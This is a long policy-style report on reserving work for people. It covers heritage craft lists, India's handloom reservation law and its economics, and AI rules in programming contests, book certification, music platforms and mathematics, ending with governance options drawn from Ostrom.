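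Under a looser label, cricket balls marked "Made in England" came from India and Pakistan and were only finished in the UK, according to *Heritage Crafts at Risk* by The MERL, a museum of English rural life. The Red List now classes hand stitching of cricket balls as extinct, while Bertram listed Harris Tweed weaving as viable in 2017. This suggests the Act helped, but one can't credit it with the whole difference. Harris Tweed had a registered mark from 1909 and was already famous, and a well-known luxury cloth is easier to sell at a premium than a cricket ball.

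### Criticisms of heritage listing

Critics of these schemes say that an official description freezes a living practice, because makers who want recognition have to keep matching it. However, the UNESCO convention defines heritage as something communities "constantly" recreate, and the UK plans to update its inventories every two years. Allowing for change in this way is a good enough answer for an inventory, since nobody loses anything by departing from an entry.

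The criticism is stronger when money or the right to use a name depends on how a craft is described. The Harris Tweed Authority can seek regulations that add requirements, but only Parliament can remove the rule that weavers work at home, even if young islanders would rather share a workshop. Still, a label needs some rigidity, because weavers who could redefine "handwoven" whenever it suited them would probably end up using power looms. The best compromise is to fix only the steps that buyers are paying for and leave everything else, including patterns and colours, to the makers.

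Critics also complain that recognition goes to whatever tourists enjoy. The Red List is less open to this than most schemes, since it includes glass eye making and industrial pottery, which few tourists would travel to see. Selling to tourists also gives makers income, which most of them lack. The UK inventory may have a different bias, towards well-organised communities. Morris dancers have national bodies that could consult their members and draft entries within the word limits, whereas a glass eye maker who works alone has no such body.

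The most serious criticism is that lists record decline without stopping it. Sheet glass was on the Red List as critically endangered and still became extinct. Heritage Crafts points out that no craft has become extinct in the UK since 2023, and it has begun to mark some as "resurgent", including hazel basket making and side saddle making. The lack of recent extinctions is weak evidence that listing works, because only two crafts have joined the extinct category since the first edition, so a two-year gap is not unusual.

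None of the 17 crafts that Bertram classed as critically endangered in the first edition, in 2017, is among the extinct crafts on the charity's status page. The two that were lost, sheet glass and the making of moulds for hand papermaking, had no entries of their own in 2017. Perhaps publicity and grants saved some of the 17, or perhaps a few determined makers can keep a craft going for decades, so that eight years is too short to test the predictions. The charity has good reason to keep looking for narrow skills that nobody has listed yet.

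Measuring what the grants achieve requires comparing recipients with similar makers who didn't get one. Heritage Crafts has had an unusually good opportunity to do this, because its Maker Relief Fund offered 50 hardship grants of £1,000 and had received 1,019 applications by June 2025. In a future round, the charity could choose recipients at random from the eligible applicants, then ask both them and the eligible applicants who missed out three years later whether they were still working and had taught anyone. Applicants might dislike a lottery, but with about twenty for every grant, most will be turned down under any system.

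Researchers can use local records to study periods before a list existed. *Living Heritage in Rural Wales* (Bonner, Thomas Lane and colleagues, 2026) combined interviews with a search of Welsh-language community newspapers. Old newspapers can show whether a practice was already fading before officials took an interest, something makers may not remember accurately.

### Designs made by AI

Julius, writing in Country Life (*Heritage craft is under serious threat*), expects hand skills to be one of the few areas where AI doesn't cost people their jobs. That may be right about making, but most crafts also involve design, and image generators can already produce an embroidery pattern in seconds. Someone who stitches that pattern by hand still uses manual skill at the point of production, so the Red List's definition wouldn't obviously exclude the result.

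The Embroiderers' Guild has a stricter rule for its members' competitions. Its *EG statement on the use of AI* allows entrants to use AI for research or brainstorming, but they must explain how they used it and create the final design themselves, before or during the stitching. The Guild keeps AI-generated images and text out of its publications, partly because it fears that members who rely on them won't develop as artists. It also warns that sellers are advertising kits with AI pictures that no embroiderer could reproduce.

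The Craft Industry Alliance's *AI Use Policy* (2025) is more open to AI. The alliance, which represents craft businesses, offers to teach its members about useful AI tools but acknowledges that developers trained some of these tools on makers' work without permission. The two bodies differ partly because a competition is meant to show what the entrant can do, whereas a shop owner may only want to write product descriptions faster.

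The Guild's rule is harder to apply than the chess ban on engines during play, because design work has no clear starting point. A member might ask an AI for twenty pictures, trace the best one, change the colours, and sincerely believe the design was their own. The Guild says it will challenge entries it doubts, but it can't tell from the finished embroidery alone who designed it. The Guild could ask entrants to keep dated sketches and any AI images they used, so that a judge can see how much of the design came from the embroiderer.

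## Reserving products for hand work by law in India

In India, a factory owner who weaves certain kinds of cloth on power looms commits a crime, even if the cloth is labeled honestly. Governments have reserved cloth for hand weavers since 1950, at first through general orders on textiles and essential goods. Power-loom owners kept challenging these orders in court, so Parliament passed a separate law to end the litigation, *The Handlooms (Reservation of Articles for Production) Act, 1985*.

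### How the Act works

The central government decides which articles to reserve after considering an expert committee's advice. The committee looks at whether hand weavers traditionally make an article or make it for mass consumption, how many jobs a reservation would create, and what the industry needs to survive. The two houses of Parliament can jointly change or cancel a reservation order. Power-loom owners have three months to stop making a newly reserved article. The government can exempt production for research, or for export if hand weavers can't meet foreign demand.

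Authorised officers can enter a manufacturer's premises, inspect the books, and seize illegal cloth and the power looms that made it. They must return what they seized if nobody starts a prosecution within six months. The central government can delegate these powers to the states. Under penalties in force since 16 June 2026, a court can imprison an offender for up to three months, impose a fine of 10,000 to 25,000 rupees per loom, or both. The offender also forfeits the cloth and the loom unless the court gives reasons for letting the offender keep them. Forfeiture may deter owners more than the fine, since they also lose the loom's future income.

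The main offence is producing reserved cloth on a power loom, so a shopkeeper who only sells the cloth doesn't commit it. Inspectors have to find a power loom making the cloth or trace the cloth back to one.

### How the order defines the articles

The government first reserved 22 articles and cut the list to 11 in July 1996 on the committee's recommendation, according to the Ministry of Textiles' *Report of Sub Committee for the Issue of Amendment of Definition* (2013). The ministry's order of September 2008 defines each article by its fibre, weave and design. A legal database reproduces the order with the Parliament of India's *Section 19 in The Handlooms (Reservation of Articles for Production) Act, 1985*. The table lists six of the articles. "Extra" threads are threads the weaver adds to form a pattern.

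| Article | Reserved for handlooms | Still open to power looms |
|---|---|---|
| Sari | Cotton, silk or blends with up to 45 percent man-made fibre, if the sari has a pattern in extra threads, a solid woven border or tie-dyed yarn | Chiffon, crepe, georgette and cotton voile saris |
| Dhoti (a man's wrapped garment) | Patterned border or end-band more than 14 mm wide | Narrower borders and bands |
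| Lungi (a wrapped skirt) | Checks or stripes in coloured yarn, with at least 64 lengthwise threads per inch | Plain lungis |
| Bedsheets and furnishings | Woven patterns | Plain sheeting |
| Shawls | Wool, pashmina, silk or cotton | Shawls of cashmilon, an acrylic yarn |
| Woollen tweed | Pure wool in a check or stripe and one particular twill weave | Other weaves and blends |

The other five are towels and similar cloths, cotton rugs, dress material, coarse wool blankets and a group of regional garments. An inspector can check most of these definitions with a ruler, a magnifying glass and a fibre test. But a manufacturer can legally avoid the restriction by making a product that falls just outside a definition, such as a dhoti with a 13 mm border or a sari with slightly more polyester.

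The Act also bans only production on the wrong kind of loom, so printing a traditional pattern onto plain cloth may be legal. Down To Earth's *Inactive act* (2008) objected to the government's view that one mechanised way of copying reserved designs fell outside the Act, and argued that no mechanised process should be allowed to duplicate them. Such a rule would protect weavers better, but officials would have to decide how closely a printed sari may resemble a woven one.

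The Act defines a handloom as any loom other than a power loom, and power as energy that doesn't come from people or animals. A pedal loom like those in the Outer Hebrides would qualify. The definition is less clear about electronic jacquards, which select the lengthwise threads to lift for each row of a pattern. The government helps hand weavers buy these devices, even though they seem to break its own census definition. The national handloom census, as quoted in NCAER's *Counting Handloom Weavers in India*, defines a handloom as one that weaves "without the use of any electricity". The ministry's sub-committee considered changing the Act's definition in 2013, but the original wording was still in force in June 2026. The government should settle whether a handloom may use electricity to select the threads as long as a person moves them.

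### The power-loom owners' challenge

Power-loom owners and textile mills challenged the Act and its first list in the Supreme Court. They argued that the list gave hand weavers a monopoly and violated the owners' constitutional rights to equality and to carry on a trade. They also said the list served no public interest, because power-loom cloth was cheaper.

Justice Mohan (1993), writing for a three-judge bench in *Parvej Aktar And Ors vs Union Of India And Ors*, rejected these arguments. He wrote that power-loom owners could still make many other kinds of cloth, while hand weavers were very poor and had no other work in the countryside. He held that even a total ban on power looms making certain articles was a reasonable restriction, given the purpose of protecting hand weavers. He also held that reservations need not last forever and that the committee should review them at least once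 a year.

The court concluded that the reservations had not seriously harmed power looms, because power looms had multiplied since 1950 despite them. But power looms would also have multiplied if nobody had enforced the rules. A government study team had found in 1974 that the protection was "substantially only on paper", and that power-loom owners made reserved goods whenever it was profitable. In Maharashtra they openly wove coloured cotton saris.

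The study team blamed an exemption for much of this. Owners with up to four power looms could legally make eight of the reserved items, and once the cloth left the building, nobody could prove whether a small or large unit had made it. The 1985 Act has no such exemption. Exempting small producers from a reserve is risky because larger ones can sell through them.

### Inspections and copies

The law is still in force. *National Handloom Day 2026*, from the government's Press Information Bureau, confirms that 11 articles remain reserved and that officials inspect power-loom units. It gives no number of inspections or prosecutions, and no estimate of how much power-loom cloth is sold in shops as handloom. Without such figures, neither side can show whether the law now works better than the orders the study team criticised.

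Even a count of prosecutions would be hard to interpret, because a low number could mean that owners obey the law or that inspectors seldom visit. A survey of shops would help more. The ministry could buy a random sample of saris and towels sold as handwoven and have experienced weavers judge how each was made, after testing the weavers on cloth of known origin. Repeating the survey every two years would show whether machine-made copies were becoming more common.

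Since 2006, producers of genuine handloom goods have also been able to use a voluntary label, the Handloom Mark. By the end of June 2026, the government had issued 29,402 registrations. India has about 2.8 million handlooms, and one registration can cover a group of weavers, so the label covers more looms than there are registrations. But only 815 shops were selling labelled goods at that point, so most buyers are unlikely to see the label where they shop.

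### Workers and earnings

The first national handloom census, in 1987–88, counted about 6.7 million weavers and allied workers, such as people who wind or dye the yarn. The count fell to about 6.5 million in 1995–96, 4.3 million in 2009–10 and 3.5 million in 2019–20. Women made up more than 72 percent of the workers in the last census, and nearly nine in ten looms were in rural areas.

A member of Parliament asked whether low incomes were driving people out of weaving. The Ministry of Textiles replied that the number of handloom households had risen to 3.14 million. That was 13 percent more than ten years earlier, but the number of workers had fallen by about 19 percent over the same period. By 2019–20, there were only 1.12 workers per household, so the household count hides the decline. The fall doesn't prove that the law failed, because some weavers may have left for better jobs, and more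 might have left if the law hadn't existed.

Handloom weavers earn very little. Textile Value Chain's *Number and Per Capita Income of Handloom Weavers* (2020) gives an average of 3,042 rupees a month per household in 2009–10, when 99 percent of weaver households earned less than 5,000. Consumer prices nearly doubled over the next ten years, so a household on the old average needed almost 6,000 rupees to buy the same things, but 67 percent of handloom households still earned less than 5,000. If the two censuses measured income in the same way, the typical household had probably become poorer.

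Weavers can be badly paid even when the law reserves their product for hand work. The gamcha, a thin cotton towel, is reserved, but in *Regarding economic condition of weavers in Bankura Parliamentary Constituency, West Bengal*, the legislator Subhas Sarkar told Parliament that a weaver in Bankura earned 20 to 25 rupees per gamcha and made two or three a day. That is 40 to 75 rupees a day, less than the government pays unskilled labourers on rural public works. The minimum wage doesn't apply, because the Ministry of Textiles treats weaving as a household activity outside the Minimum Wages Act.

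The government reports better results among weavers it has helped directly. Those who received a new workshed raised their average daily earnings by 42 percent, from 328 to 465 rupees. But their working hours rose by 60 percent, so if both figures are daily averages, they earned about 11 percent less per hour. Weavers who had too little work may still have welcomed the extra hours. Among those who received electronic jacquards, daily wages rose from 360 to 560 rupees and output rose by 55 percent. These before-and-after figures come from the department that runs the schemes, and the weavers who received equipment may have had better prospects than the rest. Still, hand weavers seem to gain most when a machine takes over part of the job.

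### Reserving products for small firms

There is much better evidence on a related policy, India's reservation of certain manufactured goods for small firms. It began in 1967 with 47 products and covered more than 1,000 by 1996. By 1999, a firm counted as small if it had at most 10 million rupees (about $200,000) of plant and machinery. Large firms already making a reserved product could continue but not expand, unless they exported most of their output. The government began removing products from the list in 1997, removed most of them between 2002 and 2008, and removed the last in 2015.

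Martin, Nataraj and Harrison (2017), in *In With the Big, Out With the Small*, used this removal to test whether the policy had created jobs. Simply comparing the country before and after would mix its effects with everything else that happened. They therefore compared 339 districts, using a measure of how exposed each one was:

exposure = factory jobs in 2000 making products later removed from the list / all factory jobs in 2000

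Exposure is based on jobs in 2000, so a district couldn't become more exposed by attracting factories after the reform. If exposed districts then gained more jobs than similar districts with little exposure, ending the reservation probably helped employment.

Each additional percentage point of district exposure was associated with about 0.785 percent more factory employment by 2007. At the average exposure of 7.6 percentage points, the gain was about 6 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 10 percent. Output also rose, but district wages showed no statistically significant change.

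The gains went mostly to firms that the policy had held back. Firms above the size limit that entered a newly opened market increased employment by about 13 percent. Small firms that had made the product under protection cut employment and output by nearly 6 percent. The policy had therefore protected small firms, as intended, but reduced employment elsewhere.

*The Reservation Laws in India and the Misallocation of Production Factors* (García-Santana and Pijoan-Mas, 2014) estimated the lost output with an economic model fitted to Indian data for 2001. In the model, people differ in how well they can run a business, and the most able run the largest firms. A cap on capital keeps able managers from expanding in the reserved sector, so they move to other sectors, and a larger number of less able managers run the reserved firms. Removing the cap raises output per worker by 6.8 percent in manufacturing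 and 2 percent in the whole economy. In the reserved sector, output per worker more than doubles. About 70 percent of the gain in manufacturing comes from additional investment, because cheaper manufactured goods make machinery cheaper.

Buyers also gained when products came off the list. Pahurkar and Soundararajan (2026), in *When Protection Ends*, found that quality and variety rose, while average prices didn't fall. They infer quality from demand, so a product that sells better than its price would predict counts as better. This measure would be risky for handloom cloth, because if buyers paid more for a power-loom sari that they wrongly believed was handwoven, the deception would be measured as higher quality.

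### How far this applies to handlooms

The small-firm policy limited how much machinery a firm could own, whereas the handloom law bans a technique, so ending them affects jobs very differently. A shirt maker freed from the size limit buys more sewing machines and hires people to run them. A cloth maker freed from the handloom law replaces hand weavers with power looms, and the 1974 study team thought each new power loom put six handlooms out of action. At that rate, 470,000 power looms could replace every handloom in India. Even if each employed one person, more than two million of today's 2.7 million weavers would have to find other work. This is an upper limit, because the law covers only 11 articles and many weavers already compete with power looms, but the potential losses are a reason not to expect the same 6 percent gain in jobs from ending the handloom law.

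Hand weavers are also mostly missing from those results, which come from registered factories. Martin and colleagues checked small unregistered workshops and found no significant effect on employment, but the estimate is imprecise. In a district with average exposure, it is consistent with anything from an 11 percent fall to a 2 percent rise. García-Santana and Pijoan-Mas assume that everyone who doesn't run a business finds paid work. The Supreme Court, by contrast, upheld the handloom law because it believed village weavers would not find other paid work.

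Two of the findings probably carry over. If the law is enforced, protected producers are likely to lose work when it ends, as the small firms did. The law also makes cloth more expensive to produce, and since the committee looks for articles of mass consumption, some of the added cost falls on poor people who buy towels and lungis.

### Protection or a trap

Defenders of the law say it protects the incomes of people with few other choices. It may well preserve work for them, but it is a weak way to raise their pay. The government can reserve towels for handlooms, but it doesn't limit how many people weave them. Where there is little other work, higher demand will tend to bring in more weavers, and merchants who buy from scattered households don't need to pay much more than before.

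The Act restricts factory owners and leaves weavers free to leave the trade, as many have, so critics go too far when they say it ties weavers to bad jobs. A fairer criticism is that the ban lets the government appear to help weavers while spending very little on them. The two main support schemes have a combined budget of 4.05 billion rupees for 2026–27, or about 1,150 rupees per worker, which a weaver with a new workshed earns in two and a half days.

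The skill argument justifies a much narrower law. Weaving an elaborate sari takes years to learn, and a few thousand well-paid weavers could preserve that skill, perhaps with a label instead of a ban. Plain towels are on the list mainly because so many people make them. A sudden repeal could impoverish those weavers, as the power loom impoverished Lancashire's hand weavers. That is a good reason to keep the ban until they have another source of income, but not to encourage their children to take up the same work.

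The government could find out how much the ban protects weavers by studying the effects of its 1996 decision to remove half the articles from the reserved list. Researchers could use the handloom censuses from just before that decision and from 2009–10 to compare districts whose weavers made articles that lost protection with districts whose weavers made articles that kept it, much as Martin and colleagues did for factories. If both groups fared equally badly, either officials were not enforcing the ban or it made little difference. In either case, weavers would lose little if the government replaced it with direct payments.

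## Applying the rules to writing, music and mathematics

A chess federation has advantages that most other bodies trying to reserve an activity for people would lack. Its officials can watch the whole performance, which ends within a few hours, and the players agree beforehand to the same list of forbidden help. Investigators can also compare a player's moves with an engine's. AI now writes prose, songs, software and proofs, and those fields lack some or all of these advantages.

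| Activity | Supervised? | Fixed time? | Agreed list of forbidden help? | Machine benchmark? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-the-board chess | Yes | Yes | Yes | An engine's score for every move |
| Online programming contests | Usually not | Yes | Mostly, but it keeps changing | Weak, since an AI can write the same solution in many ways |
| Books | No | No | Partly | None, since no sentence is objectively best |
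| Recorded music | No | No | No | None |
| Mathematical research | No | No | No | A proof checker can test whether a proof is right, but not who found it |

### Programming contests

Programming contests are the closest of these to chess. Contestants usually have a few hours to solve algorithm puzzles, and the site runs their code against hidden tests. Machines have overtaken people here too. At the 2026 AtCoder World Tour Finals, an OpenAI system solved all five problems in the algorithm division and beat every human finalist, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

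Codeforces, a large contest site, restricted AI in September 2024. The rule applies only during rounds, and people may practise with AI as they like, much as FIDE allows with engines. The Japanese site AtCoder has a more detailed rule for its algorithm contests. AtCoder (2025) lets contestants have a chatbot translate a problem, but only with a prompt the site supplies. They can't ask it to summarise the problem or find a bug. They may search the web if they avoid the AI summaries, and may use code that an AI wrote before the contest.

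AtCoder has had more trouble with its heuristic contests, in which people keep improving an approximate solution. It used to allow AI help in these contests but banned automated systems that repeatedly ran and improved a program. AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026) explains that some ordinary chat services had begun to do this in response to a standard prompt. A contestant could therefore break the rule without knowing it.

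On 29 August 2026 AtCoder banned generative AI from its short heuristic contests, apart from some translation and the code-completion features of three named products. AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) gives two main reasons: contestants' own reasoning was affecting the results less, and people could gain an advantage by paying for a better AI. The site plans separate human-only and with-AI divisions for its long contests.

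AtCoder had already banned AI code completion from its algorithm contests because it couldn't find a clear line to enforce, according to its *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC Due to Technological Advancement*. It allows completion in heuristic contests because they require much more code. Naming the permitted products makes it clear what contestants can use, but a company can make a product far more capable without changing its name. AtCoder doesn't want to keep tightening the list, and is considering an official AI with the same usage limit for everyone. Contestants could then no longer gain an advantage by spending more, but the contest would become more like correspondence chess.

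### What happened to the rankings

The share of entrants Codeforces removed from its rankings didn't change noticeably after the site introduced its AI rule, though it fell slightly in two divisions. *FAIR* (2025), a study of AI in programming contests, covers 336 rated Codeforces rounds from 2022 to 2025, with 4.8 million entries. The site removed 2 to 3 percent of entrants in the two easiest divisions, about 1.8 percent in Division 2 and 0.18 percent in Division 1, where the strongest contestants compete.

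These removals can still change honest contestants' rankings a good deal. After Codeforces removed suspected cheats from its Goodbye 2025 round, the contestant ink65536 rose from 3,141st to 3,017th, which means about 4 percent of the higher-ranked accounts were removed. ink65536 attributes all of the cheating to AI, but some of the removed contestants may have copied from each other.

*FAIR* argues that the site misses most of the AI use. It found that after the rule, a larger share of accepted programs were in Python and many more contestants submitted solutions at nearly regular intervals. But the timing measure is weak, because someone who solves three problems leaves only two gaps to compare. If those gaps vary at random, as waiting times often do, between one in seven and one in five honest contestants would meet the study's threshold for regular timing. The number of contestants who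 meet it could also have grown because more people solved at least three problems.

The interviews are more convincing. One participant had seen people use AI in thirty contests without setting off the automatic checks. A moderator at Luogu, another contest site, said the staff could catch two hundred AI cheats in an evening, but the cheats would return the next week with new accounts. Of the 207 contestants surveyed, 89 percent considered AI use in an official contest to be cheating, but only about 61 percent trusted organisers to enforce the ban fairly.

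Moderators have no benchmark comparable to a chess engine, so they rely on a combination of suspicious signs. In March 2026 the Codeforces coordinator Vladosiya defended a ban on a contestant who had renamed variables for no obvious reason, changed his spacing inconsistently and solved a hard problem in four and a half minutes. He had also done far better than usual in three contests in a row and had broken the site's rules before. The contestant said he moved between problems and used two code editors. Vladosiya admitted that absolute proof was impossible but argued that cheaters would overwhelm the site if it waited for it.

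Nobody knows how often honest contestants show these signs, though together they look suspicious. FIDE's z-score is at least an attempt to estimate the equivalent for honest chess players. Codeforces could find out how common the signs are among honest contestants by counting them in programs from before 2022, when AI was much worse at these problems.

### Books certified as human-written

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched its Human Authored mark in January 2025. At first it certified only single-author books by members (Publishers Weekly, 2025). It now accepts non-members and co-authors. By March 2026, more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles (Literary Hub, 2026).

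The Authors Guild's Human Authored mark allows a very small amount of AI text. The *Human Authored FAQ* permits software that corrects spelling or grammar word by word, but not software that rewrites whole sentences. An author can use AI to suggest the title or compile the index, because the mark covers only the body of the book.

The rule is less clear about ideas. The Guild's guidance allows authors to use AI for outlining and brainstorming "only at a very high level". Having AI develop the plot and characters "falls outside of the spirit" of the mark, even if the author writes every sentence. A novelist who did this would break the guidance but still meet the definition, which covers only the text. If the Guild means to enforce the guidance, it should add this restriction to the definition.

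The mark depends on the author's signature. According to the FAQ, the outside company checks only who the author is, although Literary Hub describes authors submitting their work for outside verification. The Guild doesn't vet the books. It limits how many new titles an author can register in a year, publishes a database readers can search, and can take legal action against anyone who misuses the mark.

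The Guild argues that publishers also rely on a signed promise that a book is the author's original work. The comparison is partly fair, but a false promise about AI is much less likely to be discovered, because a plagiarised novel has an original that some reader may recognise and a novel written by an AI usually doesn't.

Software that detects AI text doesn't yet solve this. The Authors Guild knows of no truly reliable test but may buy one if it finds one. Even a fairly good detector would wrongly flag many authors who followed the rule. Suppose 100 of the 5,000 certified titles broke the rule, and a detector caught 90 of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. Those wrongly flagged would number 49, more than a third of all the flagged books.

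The detector would also have to distinguish a trifling amount of AI text from a larger amount. Tests on passages written entirely by a person or entirely by an AI wouldn't show whether it could. The Guild would need to test it on whole books, including some that people had edited with AI, and repeat the tests as new models came out. Until it has done these tests, the Guild should treat a detector's result as a reason to ask for an author's drafts, not as proof.

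### Bandcamp's ban on AI music

Bandcamp, an online record store, announced in January 2026 that it would no longer accept music that AI had generated "wholly or in substantial part". Its aim, quoted in Rolling Stone UK, is for fans to have confidence that people made the music they find there.

The word "substantial" in Bandcamp's rule is hard to apply. Ars Technica's *Bandcamp bans purely AI-generated music from its platform* (2026) points out that musicians also use AI for smaller jobs, such as cleaning up a recording or suggesting chords. People could reasonably disagree about whether the rule bans a song that a musician wrote and played but had an AI sing. Bandcamp could make the rule clearer by listing the parts that a person must do, as the Harris Tweed Act does for cloth.

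Bandcamp relies on listeners to report suspicious music, which its staff then review. In the notice, which Bess reproduces in *Bandcamp bans AI music from the platform*, the company reserves the right to remove any music "on suspicion of being AI generated". This standard is far lower than FIDE's. It needn't be as high as the standard for a ban from all official chess, because a shop can choose what it sells and a musician can go elsewhere. But a mistake still costs an honest musician sales, and a rival could make a false report. Bandcamp should at least let musicians respond with their project files, which would show how they built up a recording.

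Checking every song by ear would be hard. The streaming service Deezer estimated in November 2025 that people were uploading 50,000 fully AI-generated songs to it every day, according to Relix. If each song lasts three minutes, listening to those alone would take more than 300 people working full-time.

Spotify allows AI music, but it has tightened its policy against impersonation, added a spam filter and introduced AI disclosures in song credits. It told reporters that it had removed 75 million spam tracks in a year. This suits listeners who don't mind AI music as long as nobody fakes their favourite singer. It does less for those who want to pay only human musicians, because they have to trust whatever the uploader discloses.

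### Mathematics after the Riemann proof

In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic announced an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. A proof checker, a program that tests each logical step, confirmed it. The Association for Human Mathematics objected in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody could reasonably claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it. It also complained that AI companies were asking scientists to entrust their research to machines the companies control.

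The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis but is withholding the money for now. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that mathematicians must first understand the proof and broadly accept it. This condition requires human involvement but doesn't reserve the prize for human discoveries, since an AI-generated proof could apparently meet it once enough mathematicians had worked through it.

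No mathematical body appears to have reserved an open problem or a major research prize for unaided people. School contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad forbid outside help, but their organisers already know the answers and want to see what the students can do. In research, other mathematicians also want to know the answer.

The most widely supported proposals concern disclosure and credit. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which has more than 4,400 signatories. The declaration asks mathematicians to disclose the tools they use, take full responsibility for their papers and give credit only to people. It warns that AI often harms students and early-career mathematicians most, but it doesn't ask anyone to leave particular problems to them.

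In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, declared a "severe misalignment" between their field and the technology industry (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, however, draws on conversations with more than 20 mathematicians, many of whom were optimistic about AI's effect on their own work, at least in the near future.

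Some mathematicians want to avoid AI altogether to preserve a role for people, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Lazić (2026), in *Where I Stand on AI*, takes this position and attacks papers that their authors describe as "AI generated, human verified". He compares the practice to a professor taking a student's proof, tidying it up and publishing it under the professor's name alone. The comparison is a good argument against claiming to have discovered the proof, but not against publishing it with an honest account of its origin.

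Lazić expects mathematicians to split into two groups, with those who refuse AI ignoring the results of those who embrace it. This would be a voluntary reserve, maintained by reputation. But he assumes that colleagues and students will know who uses AI, and a mathematician working alone can use it as secretly as a novelist can. Those who refuse AI would also have to ignore correct theorems that bear on their own work, which is much harder than ignoring chess games played by engines.

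In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposes almost the opposite of a reserve. He would give no credit for any part of a paper that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. By that rule, Magnus Carlsen would get no credit for a good move that Stockfish could also find. The rule may help a journal decide what a paper adds to knowledge, but it is a poor way to judge whether a student has learned to prove theorems. It would also be hard on anyone who spent four years on a thesis, because a new model released in the final month could remove the credit.

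Reserving open problems would be even harder. Once somebody publishes a proof, nobody else can be the first to find one, whereas a chess player can always start another game. Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that good open problems are "being mined in a non-renewable fashion". Tao adds that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can trigger a massive AI effort to solve it. A published list of problems reserved for people might therefore prompt AI efforts to solve them.

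Training is easier to reserve, because a student can learn from proving something others already know. A doctoral committee could give a candidate an unfamiliar problem and a blackboard for an afternoon, with no devices in the room. This would show whether the candidate could do mathematics without help, though not who had found the main result in the thesis.

### Supervising, recording or signing

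Supervising the work gives the best evidence that it was unaided, but this takes a lot of staff, as it does at FIDE's world events, and limits how many people can take part. AtCoder is considering making its on-site heuristic contests human-only, or at least restricting AI there much more than online. The moderators interviewed for *FAIR* thought close supervision of online rounds was impractical. A contest site could hold its prize finals in a hall and accept that some people will cheat in the casual rounds.

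Supervision doesn't suit work that takes months. A concert shows that a musician can play a song, but the audience can't tell who wrote it.

A recording lets someone check the work later. Writers can keep dated drafts, and programmers can record their screens. Storing these records costs little, but reviewing them takes time, and a screen recording may capture private messages. *WDC Report on a Case of Cheating* describes how the World Cube Association, which governs competitive puzzle-cube solving, used footage in a case against a well-known competitor. The association let the competitor submit videos, disqualified every result it couldn't confirm as valid, and banned the competitor for two and a half years.

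Video works well for cubes because a solve is short and happens in front of the camera. A novelist's screen recording would show the sentences appearing but not a second computer that the novelist was copying from. False starts and deleted chapters are more convincing, though a determined cheat could ask an AI to invent those too. Recordings may be most useful to honest people who come under suspicion. Screen video would have helped the Codeforces contestant, for example, if he really was switching between two editors.

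A signed declaration is the cheapest of the three methods and the only one that is easy to apply to thousands of books. The Authors Guild charges non-members $10 a title and members nothing. Even if it had charged for all 5,000 titles, it would have collected only $50,000, and it expects that enforcing the mark could easily cost six figures. Contest sites also depend on honesty. AtCoder's *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC and ARC Due to Technological Advancement* describes competitive programming as a contest based on participants' conscience, though the site is considering legal action against clear violations.

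The penalty for a false declaration deters people only if they might get caught. If a false claim earns an author $2,000 and the chance of exposure is one in 50, the penalty must exceed $100,000 before cheating loses money on average. Few organisations could collect that much from a struggling writer. A declaration also fails with people who sincerely misjudge their own use of AI, like the go students who felt they were still in control.

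The Guild could strengthen its declaration by asking authors to keep their drafts and by checking a random 2 percent of titles, or 100 of the current 5,000. If each check took four hours, including a conversation with the author about how the book changed, one person could finish all 100 in ten weeks.

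## Who should govern such reserves, and how

Chess players, through their federations, banned engines from their own games. In India, ministers rather than factory owners decided which cloth power looms may not weave. Most other reserves fall between these two, and how much anyone should be forced to comply depends largely on who would suffer without the rule.

### Options from least to most intervention

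| Option | Who decides | Who pays | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it to the participants | Clubs, federations and guilds | Members and sponsors | Chess |
| Protect truthful labels | Lawmakers and producers | Buyers who choose to pay more | Harris Tweed |
| Fund practice and teaching | Governments and charities | Taxpayers and donors | Japan's living national treasures |
| Require unaided practice in some jobs | Regulators and employers | Employers and their customers | Airline pilots |
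| Exclude machines by law | Governments | Machine owners and all buyers | Indian handlooms |

Anyone setting up a reserve should choose the least intrusive measure that would work, and explain why a less intrusive one would fail. A chess federation can police its own events, so it needs little from the state. Glove makers may need a labeling law, because a factory can label machine-made gloves "handmade". A training grant helps only if a lack of training is the problem, which it wasn't for mouth-blown sheet glass. Requiring unaided practice makes sense when strangers depend on the skill. A ban on machines needs the strongest justification, since it binds people who get nothing from it.

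### Ostrom's principles for shared resources

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described communities that had managed a shared fishery, forest or irrigation canal themselves for generations, even though any user could damage it by taking too much. Many economists had expected users to ruin such a resource unless the state or a private owner took control. In 1980, the members of nine linked irrigation societies in the Philippines each gave about 39 days of unpaid work, much of it spent rebuilding a dam of bamboo, leaves and rock that the river destroyed every rainy season. Attendance was about 94 percent.

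The detailed rules differed so much from place to place that Ostrom looked for more general features of the systems that had lasted. She listed eight:

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and people who take more contribute more.
- Most of the people who live under the rules can help change them.
- The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
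- Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness of the offence.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government lets users organise themselves.
- In large systems, small groups run local matters within larger bodies.

Chess fits most of this list. The Laws of Chess state what help players may not use, arbiters settle many disputes on the spot, and national federations under FIDE handle most small cases. The Korean and Chinese go associations also make their own rules and judge breaches of them. Crafts vary more. The Harris Tweed Act sets a clear boundary, but weavers who want to change it have to persuade Parliament. India's handloom law fits worst, because ministers choose which articles to reserve, inspectors answer to the government, and much of the cost falls on power-loom owners and buyers.

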